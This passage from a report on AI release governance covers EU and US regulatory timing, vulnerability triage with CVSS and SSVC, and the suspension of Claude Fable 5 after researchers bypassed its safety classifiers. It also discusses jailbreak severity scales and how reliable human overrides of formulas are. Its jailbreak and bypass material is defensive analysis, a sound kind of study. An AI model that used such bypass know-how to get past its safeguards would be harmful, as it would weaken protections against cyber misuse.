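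The assistant is almost certainly a medical device as well. Under the EU's medical device regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or prediction in individual patients. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. The AI Act treats products that need such an assessment as high-risk, so the assistant qualifies by both routes. The medical device rules apply now; the omnibus did not postpone them.

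If a system is both a listed use and a medical device, the omnibus settles which assessment procedure applies but not when the rules start to apply. The provider follows the procedure for medical devices, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements. The start date could be December 2027, as for other listed uses, or August 2028, the date the law firm CMS gives for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The cautious choice is December 2027. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft when the omnibus was published in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

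Existing systems get a further concession. If the provider lawfully sells the assistant before the high-risk duties begin, those duties apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. From the start date onwards, each release therefore raises the question of whether the update is significant enough to end the concession, which the gate can't determine.

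This could discourage a provider from making its system safer. If the triage provider found the blood pressure error in 2028, fixing it by restricting the model to readings from the current visit might count as a significant change and trigger the full set of duties. Leaving the error in place would limit the provider's legal exposure, but the assistant would continue to rank about 300 patients a year too low. The provider should correct the error and accept the duties. The concession does not cover the ban on intimate imagery, so the image provider can't rely on having launched its editor early.

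### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at laboratories that build frontier models. The triage provider can close these rows after checking that it does not train such a model itself.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its own risk management framework and follow it, but sets no maximum score that a laboratory could add to its gate. An assessor who waives a block against the terms of that framework may now be breaking the law as well as company policy.

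New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must register from November 2026, as WXXI News reported in October. A laboratory planning a January release needs to know before then whether its California documents also meet New York's requirements.

The Carnegie report describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by SB 53, but similar laws can differ in their dates and whom they cover. The laboratory should give Illinois its own row and take the dates and coverage from the statute. Until the laboratory's lawyers confirm these details, it is safer to assume that the Illinois law covers the next release.

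Much also depends on how California applies its law. According to the Carnegie report, the state's early choices include how much detail frameworks need and how to handle incident reports. A laboratory that keeps the full evidence for each release, including the reasons for any override, can adapt if California later asks for more detail.

### Working with unfinished standards

Many providers would like a standard that tells them how to comply. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that manufacturers who rely on a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal automatically count as complying with the corresponding law. Codes of practice under the AI Act do not give this protection.

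The quality management standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft, dated May 2026 and marked as subject to change without notice. Germany's public consultation on it ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, lists publication for 30 March 2027.

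The draft may be closer to its final form than it appears. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut for AI standards, under which the standards bodies can skip the formal vote after a positive consultation and leave the comments for the next version. If they do so here, the first edition could contain faults that people have already pointed out.

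The draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level, so the triage provider has to choose one. If it accepts at most five unnoticed severe failures a year, and nurses notice 95% of failures, it has to show a severe failure rate of 0.05% or less. By the rule of three, the provider needs 6,000 test cases without a severe failure to show this, twice as many as it has.

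The provider can start on those tests now because it needs them whatever the standard's final wording. The reviewer should record which draft the provider used and mark any decision that depends on that draft's exact wording. The reviewer should reopen those decisions when the standard is published and again when the Commission cites it. The provider should not claim the legal protection that comes with citation until then.

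Some of the Commission's guidance will also arrive late. Its guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws are due by 1 August 2027. The deadline for deciding where those laws already give equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be reduced, is 2 August. A template for monitoring systems after launch is due by 2 September. These dates leave three or four months before a duty that begins in December 2027, but the triage provider needs 13. The provider should begin with the Act itself and leave room in its plan for corrections.

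### What rule-tracking software can do

Software can do much of the work of keeping the register. It can monitor official journals, compare the old and new versions of an article, copy the dates and alert the owner of every system tagged as an image generator. It will probably miss fewer changes than a lawyer using a spreadsheet, and a company that sells in 30 countries may need it.

Someone still has to check the dates. iTeh Standards lists the consultation stage of the draft risk standard with a start date of 7 May 2026 and a due date of 12 February 2025. A program that relied on the due date would mark the stage as overdue before it had begun. For the triage assistant, the program could correctly copy both high-risk dates from the omnibus without identifying which one applies.

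Vague terms such as "reasonable and adequate" cause more trouble. Under the omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood in the specific case. A language model can write a plausible memo on whether the image editor meets that standard, and may find arguments that a lawyer would miss. But no court will have ruled on these words before the ban takes effect, so the model has no settled answer to look up. The memo also depends on facts about filters, complaints and actual use that someone has to supply and verify. If its conclusion is "probably lawful", a person with authority over the release has to decide whether that is good enough.

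The answer can also change even if the law doesn't. If other companies develop much better filters by 2028, safeguards that were adequate in December 2026 may no longer match the state of the art. A program that compares legal texts would not detect this, so the register needs a date for reviewing the safeguards even if nobody amends the ban.

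## Reviewing a release when a new vulnerability is found

A provider can't plan months ahead for a review prompted by a new vulnerability, as it can for a new law with a start date. Attackers may already be using the vulnerability when the provider first hears of it. In an AI system, the vulnerability can be an ordinary software flaw or a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

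### What a passed safeguard test covers

A safeguard test result covers only the attacks the testers tried. Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Kumari in *Explained*. If someone then found a prompt that worked every time, adding it to the set would raise the rate only from 4.40% to 4.41%, but anyone who knew the prompt would get through on every attempt.

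The rule of three doesn't help here, because attackers don't pick their prompts at random. They pick the ones that work.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, ran the same attacks against four frontier models. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in those two models and none in the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because all four models faced the same attacks, this is good evidence that the strongest two are harder to break, but much weaker evidence that nobody can break them. Fable 5 had withstood thousands of hours of testing before its release in June, and researchers still found a bypass within three days.

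### From a report to a response

According to the triage provider's scan log, the security lead has a week to find out whether the assistant uses a flawed version of a library that opens scanned referral letters. If the flawed version opens a file that an attacker has built to exploit it, the attacker can run programs on the server.

The security lead first confirms the flaw by feeding a harmless test file to a copy of the assistant. One success is enough to confirm most software flaws, but a jailbreak can fail once and work the next time. If a reviewer tries a reported jailbreak 20 times without success, the jailbreak's true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, so a few failures don't justify closing the report.

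The provider also has an interest in finding that a report is minor, because it pays for the fix. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that laboratories listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee any action. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so he sees these disputes from the researchers' side. Still, someone who is not responsible for the release date should confirm the report.

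Next, the security lead finds out which systems are affected. The provider's list of software components shows that an appointment tool uses the same library. For a jailbreak, the reviewer would try the technique on every model and product that relies on the same safeguard.

The reviewer then judges what harm the flaw enables beyond what attackers can already do. At this hospital group, someone with a stolen staff account can read patient records without the flaw. With it, they could also change triage scores or shut the assistant down. For a jailbreak, the reviewer tries the same request on older models and ordinary security tools. If they produce the same result, blocking that result in one model protects few people.

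The assessor judges exposure by checking who can reach the flaw, what the system has permission to do, and whether the logs show that anyone has exploited it. The assessor can then choose a response.

| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | The flaw adds little harm, or few people can reach it | People get hurt if that judgement is wrong |
| Patch | A fix can arrive before attackers are likely to act | The fix may cause new errors, so it has to pass the gate too |
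| Restrict | The danger comes from certain users, functions or permissions | Honest users lose something they need |
| Withdraw | Severe harm could occur before a narrower measure takes effect | Everyone loses the system, and the deployer needs a fallback |

A provider can combine these measures. The hospital group could stop the assistant from opening letters and have nurses read them until the patch arrives.

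### One flaw under CVSS and SSVC

In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The base score describes the flaw in general, and environmental metrics adjust it for a particular organisation's installation.

In version 3.1, the score is the sum of an exploitability part and an impact part. In its usual setting, anyone on the internet can attack the letter library (weight 0.85), the attack is simple (0.77), and the attacker needs neither an account (0.85) nor any action by a user (0.85). A successful attack completely compromises the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data (0.56 each).

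Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 9.8, which CVSS classes as critical.

At the hospital group, staff scan paper letters on the internal network, so an attacker would have to be on that network and have a staff account. The weights for access and for accounts both fall to 0.62, which lowers exploitability to 2.07 and the total to 8.0, classed as high. The hospital group can also mark the accuracy and availability of triage scores as especially important, but this doesn't raise the total because the impact part is already at its maximum.

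In 2019, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute introduced an alternative, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree that leads to an action. Software suppliers and the organisations that install their software use different trees because they make different decisions. The hospital group answers four questions.

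| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Are attackers exploiting the flaw? | No known attacks and no public attack code |
| How exposed is the system? | Controlled, on the internal network only |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | No, each attack needs a staff account |
| How much would it harm people and the hospital's work? | High |

These answers lead to "scheduled", which means the hospital group should fix the flaw during regular maintenance. The other possible results are to defer the fix, make it out of cycle (sooner than regular maintenance), or make it immediately.

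If the hospital group has a rule to patch anything scoring 7 or more within a week, the CVSS score requires an urgent change to a system that nurses are using, while under SSVC the patch can wait for next month's maintenance. If attackers begin using the flaw against other hospitals ten days later, the first answer in the SSVC tree changes and the result becomes "out of cycle", but the CVSS environmental score remains 8.0. With CVSS 3.1's optional metric for the state of attack code, the score would have risen from 7.3 to 8.0, but both scores are rated high.

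Evidence about actual attacks supports giving exploitation more weight. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, compared scores with observed attacks in October 2023. Of about 80,000 flaws that scored 7 or more, attackers exploited about 4% over the next 30 days. A longer study by Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found evidence of attacks on only about 5% of all flaws published between 2009 and 2018. Both figures exclude attacks that nobody noticed, but a team that treats every high score as an emergency will spend most of its effort on flaws that attackers ignore.

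SSVC fails in a different way, when users misjudge their own systems. For example, a hospital that wrongly believes its network is closed will rate its exposure as "controlled" and delay an urgent patch by a month.

US government agencies are moving towards this kind of assessment. In June 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told civilian federal agencies to stop using its catalogue of known exploited flaws as the main basis for patching. According to a summary by the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), agencies must now weigh the likelihood of exploitation and the affected system's importance and environment.

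Jailbreaks are harder to grade than software flaws. A software patch usually removes a flaw, but a new classifier may block a jailbreak only most of the time. The harm a jailbreak adds also depends on what other models can do, which can change within weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used.

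Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, which Anthropic described in detail after the model's return.

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, or finding vulnerabilities that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
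| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing known vulnerabilities | Allow |

The blocked requests in the last two groups form a safety margin. Refusing some harmless requests lowers the chance of letting a dangerous one through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

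Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor and a competitor, found a way past the classifiers. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). Amazon then raised the matter with senior US officials on Thursday 11 June. It doesn't seem to be publicly known whether the government had asked for the test.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners. This one required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check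 nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

A reviewer can restrict a system to certain users only if the provider has already built a way to tell users apart. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality.

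Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government, Amazon and others. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

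The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no rate, so outsiders can't weigh the extra false alarms against the benefit. In an invented example, users make a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them use the bypass. A classifier that stops 99 of those 100 and wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of the others would block about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for each bypass it stops. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 users get an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

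### The dispute over how serious it was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the directive, called the bypass narrow. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

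The statement did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the post of 30 June discloses. That sounds considerably worse than what the statement described. In Anthropic's follow-up tests, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and Kimi K2.7, an open-source model. Several less capable models also found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but other researchers with access to the report could repeat them.

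The government's concern is harder to assess because Anthropic says the letter cited national security without giving details, so most of what is public comes from officials' remarks and press reports. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that a credible partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or remove the model. Sacks wrote that "Dario refused," according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

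According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, officials said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. But a source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had 90 minutes to remove it and no earlier warning of a national security threat. The government also reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had already used the technique. It is unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion with the company.

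Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, says she was the only outside expert to read the report behind the ban. According to Techzine, she concluded that no jailbreak had occurred and that the model had done standard defensive work. She also joined roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders in asking the government to reverse the ban. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that their open letter argued the ban took a tool away from defenders while Chinese alternatives filled the gap. Most of the signatories had presumably not read the report, so their letter is better evidence of the ban's effect on defenders than of how severe the bypass was.

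Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor at most, but says Techzine knows very little about the details. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive.

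On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about what this technique added to an attacker's abilities. But the government has a stronger argument than the one its officials made. The bypass gave users only what weaker models could do, while the model behind the safeguards could do far more. If researchers got past the outer edge of those safeguards within three days, others might soon get further, and a government that feared this could reasonably want to act before there was proof that anyone had. Anthropic would reply that the technique reached only the safety margin, which exists to absorb such failures. Neither side's public evidence shows whether a bypass at the edge makes a deeper one more likely.

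The parties had competent people, and several of them had the same report, yet their assessments ranged from no jailbreak to grounds for cutting off every foreign user. Adding human review to an automated test may therefore not settle how severe a finding is. The case doesn't show how often experts disagree on the facts alone, because the parties had different interests and the government may have had intelligence that the others lacked.

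### Scoring a jailbreak on four dimensions

After the ban, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It follows the example of CVSS, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes, and has four dimensions:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on.
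- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

In the draft that Anthropic published in July, a reviewer adds the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

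Adding the scores can hide a difference in capability gain. A jailbreak that gives attackers expert-level help, scoring 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other three dimensions, has a total of 7. So does one that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its own framework for rating jailbreaks. The framework keeps the four dimensions under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating, so a jailbreak that adds little capability can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find and use. The Forum is inviting comments until 21 December, and companies should not yet rely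 on the scores.

Much of the dispute over Fable 5 would recur in scoring capability gain. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique gave an attacker no additional capability, which would put it at level 0 of Anthropic's draft. Someone who thought the technique could unlock more would score it higher. The criterion is sensible, but Anthropic had just defended itself on the same criterion.

A reviewer also has to decide which tools count as already available. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used software library, to show how the answer changes over time. A model jailbroken into finding that flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero. Scoring this way is reasonable for a single jailbreak, but the baseline rises with every capable model released to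 the public. If several companies each release a slightly stronger model and compare it with the others, every jailbreak can score low while attackers' abilities keep growing.

The other three scores also involve judgement. Breadth depends on how many tasks the tester tried, and a tester who stops after two may call a broad jailbreak narrow. Ease of weaponisation depends on whose effort the tester measures. Discoverability can change quickly. Few people knew the Amazon technique on 11 June, but the press had described it within days. The reviewer should therefore record the date of each rating and the tools used for comparison, and score the jailbreak again when the rating is old or the list of tools is out of date.

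## Getting reliable judgements from human assessors

People have to judge how serious a jailbreak is, whether a new use changes the risk, and whether a signal deserves a review. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, people with the same report reached opposite conclusions, so at least some of them were wrong. An organisation that relies on such judgements needs to know when they make a formula's results better or worse.

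### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who mostly trusted formulas, gave a strong argument for sometimes overruling them. In a 1954 book, he imagined a formula that predicts, from a man's habits, that the man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

Meehl was answering colleagues such as Gordon Allport, who thought we can learn little about one person from statistics about a group. Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. But the fact that everyone is unique gives an observer no reason to raise an estimate rather than lower it, unlike a specific fact about the person, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

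An override helps only if the fact behind it is relevant to the outcome, the gate's formula has not already used that fact, and the assessor gives it the right weight. If the hospital group stops nurses from seeing patients with low scores, that fact meets the first two conditions, because the gate never measured what nurses do. Blocking the triage assistant because its ratio of flag rates fell by 0.014 fails the second condition, because the gate has already counted that change.

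The hardest part is usually deciding how much a fact should change the estimate. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of going to the cinema. A broken leg rules the trip out, so it needs hardly any weighing. A sprained ankle is harder to weigh, because it might lower the chance to 80% or to 20%. Most facts about a release are closer to the sprained ankle, because they matter but it is unclear how much.

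People can also find too many exceptions to a formula. Suppose a yes-or-no formula is right in 90 of 100 cases and an observer overrides it in 20. Even if the observer corrects all ten errors, the other ten overrides spoil correct predictions, so accuracy stays at 90%. Anyone who overrides such a formula more than twice as often as it is wrong will always lower its accuracy.

Accuracy is the wrong measure when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If releasing an unsafe system does 20 times as much damage as delaying a safe one, an assessor should block a release once the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Blocking at that threshold could be worthwhile even if most of the blocked systems turned out to be safe. An assessor should therefore waive a block only when more than 95% sure that the system is safe.

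### Experts against formulas

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and were about as accurate as the experts in most of the others. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) found a similar advantage for statistical methods in 67 studies of mental health practitioners. In their strictest sample, these methods were 13% more accurate.

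These comparisons mainly test how well people combine facts, which a formula does the same way every time. They are weaker evidence about people who have relevant information that the formula leaves out. An assessor who forms an overall impression from the gate's five results is doing a task that experts tend to do worse than a formula. The assessor's time is better spent finding out what the hospital does with the scores.

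The success of these formulas only partly supports relying on the gate, though. Statisticians usually fit a predictive formula to many past cases with known outcomes, but nobody derived the gate's tolerance of 0.02 from releases that later harmed patients. A good assessor may therefore have less of a disadvantage against the gate than a clinician has against a well-fitted formula.

### Judges who override an algorithm

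Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges saw the score alongside details that the algorithm ignored, such as the full charges and signs of mental illness. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

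Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a strict judge sees less misconduct just by releasing fewer people. They also had to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers measured how misconduct rose as judges released more of the people at or below a given risk score, then extrapolated to a judge who released all of them.

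Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of all judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had similar politics to their colleagues and about as much experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their use of the extra facts seems to have set them apart. In a survey, Angelova and colleagues found that the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race.

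The 90% figure should not be applied to release assessors. These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of under five minutes, whereas an assessor may have days and can telephone the hospital. The finding that applies best to assessors is that access to extra facts does not guarantee good use of them.

Good assessors would be harder to identify than good judges. The researchers had about 610 cases per judge and still considered their estimates too imprecise to tell reliably how well any individual judge performed. An assessor who decides 20 releases a year would need about 30 years to decide as many cases. A company also never sees what a blocked release would have done, and it has no similar releases randomly assigned to other assessors for comparison.

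The same paper summarises an experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and others. Seeing an algorithm's prediction did not make the radiologists more likely to reach the right decision on average unless they also received contextual information. This supports giving the assessor of a release the context comparison along with the gate's results.

### Managers who override a hiring test

Slow feedback can't be the whole explanation for bad overrides. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could ignore it. The researchers counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible for that pool of applicants.

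Across 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with employment 6% to 7% shorter for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate. Early departures mattered to these firms because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. At the firms that measured output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the exceptions had brought in more productive people.

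The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overridden the test. The result held in applicant pools with at least as many greens as hires, where this is less likely to have happened.

The managers' exceptions did not outlast the higher-rated applicants whom the managers passed over and hired in a later month, as they should have if the managers knew something good about them that the test had missed. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference was clearer when the managers had hired a red first. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the red, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

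Most workers left within months, so the firms could have told managers how their exceptions turned out. But these managers were recruiters who probably did not supervise the people they hired, and they may seldom have learned the results. A release assessor can also miss the results of a decision if the provider sends incident reports only to its support team. The provider can easily send the reports to the assessor too, but it is harder to shorten the time before harm becomes visible.

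### Deference, anchoring and noise

People also override automated recommendations too rarely. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes officers who used a software tool when deciding whether to detain people. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release and began recommending detention much more often. The officers became only slightly more likely to override it, and their supervisors offset some of that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

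The officers may have been obeying what they took to be an instruction from their employer rather than trusting the software. Either way, a second layer of review made the first less effective. A release process with two approvals can fail the same way if the second reviewer mainly checks whether the first followed the gate.

A recommendation can affect a decision even when it adds no information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article on judges in Kentucky, explains that adding recommendations changed decisions even though the risk predictions stayed the same.

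Anchoring could produce this effect, because an anchored judgement stays too close to the first number or verdict a person sees, such as the word "pass" at the top of a gate report. Albright favours another explanation, that a judge who follows a recommendation has less to fear if the decision goes wrong. Hiding the gate's verdict until assessors have written their own ratings deals with anchoring, but it doesn't change the incentives of an assessor who expects blame for blocking a good release and none for approving a bad one that passed every test.

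A launch date makes that fear worse. The closest evidence again comes from judges, this time those who face competitive elections. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the pressure altered their decisions without noticeably improving them. Detention is probably the easier decision for a judge to defend before an election, whereas approval is usually easier for an assessor to defend before a launch.

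Deadlines also leave assessors less time to find unusual problems that automated thresholds miss. Anthropic now releases models a month or two apart and gives outside testers only days, as thezvi complains. A tester with three days can rerun known attacks but will struggle to investigate something that just looks odd. Some of OpenAI's testers had only that kind of impression to go on with GPT-4o.

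Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, whether two assessors disagree or one assessor would answer differently on another day. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) gives an example of the second kind. After a weaker judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. Stronger judges showed no such reaction. An assessor who has just dealt with a serious incident may likewise become stricter with the next AI release, whatever its merits.

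Averaging several independent judgements reduces noise, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It does not remove an error that everyone shares.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Anthropic has relied on this kind of judgement for one of its most important thresholds. Its AI Safety Levels require stronger safeguards for more capable models, and one threshold for the fourth level concerned automated AI research. To assess it, Anthropic asked whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists an "internal model use survey" among its autonomy tests.

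In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on people's impressions to judge whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores that the company had used to rule the threshold out, so Anthropic turned to staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and to a survey of employees. Specialist teams wrote up the evidence, an internal team called Alignment Stress Testing criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

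In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined the survey of sixteen employees. The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

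Eleven chose that answer at first. Anthropic followed up with the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The accurate result, in METR's wording, was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer the question.

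Fifteen answers of "below 50%" could mean that everyone put the probability at 1% or that everyone put it at 40%. A 40% chance of crossing a threshold for catastrophic risk would be alarming, so the answers to the main question could not show that the risk was very low.

The survey's wording may also have pushed people towards the reassuring answer. The title named the safety level at stake, the first lines described the survey as a main input to "ruling out or in" that level, and the central question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The follow-up could correct only overestimates. If one of the eleven had misread the question and underestimated the model, nobody would have gone back to ask. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

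Critics outside the company objected that the judges were employees. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by thezvi, pointed to "the clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure". Employees are worth asking because they have used the model on the work in question, which most outsiders have not. But they also talk to one another, read the same internal results and work for a company that wants to launch the model.

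Shared errors make a panel smaller than it looks. If n people's errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. With 16 employees and a correlation of 0.5, that is 16 / 8.5, or about two. The true correlation is unknown, but at 0.5 even a survey of 1,000 colleagues would still be worth only about two independent people. METR asks for a larger sample, which would help with noise. Adding a few people who don't share the employees' information and incentives would probably help more.

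METR's randomised trials of AI tools for programmers have also made it sceptical of people's ability to estimate AI's effect on their work. Besides a larger sample, it recommends neutral wording, a lowest answer such as "<1% chance" or a space to enter any percentage, and a clear account of how long each participant had used the model.

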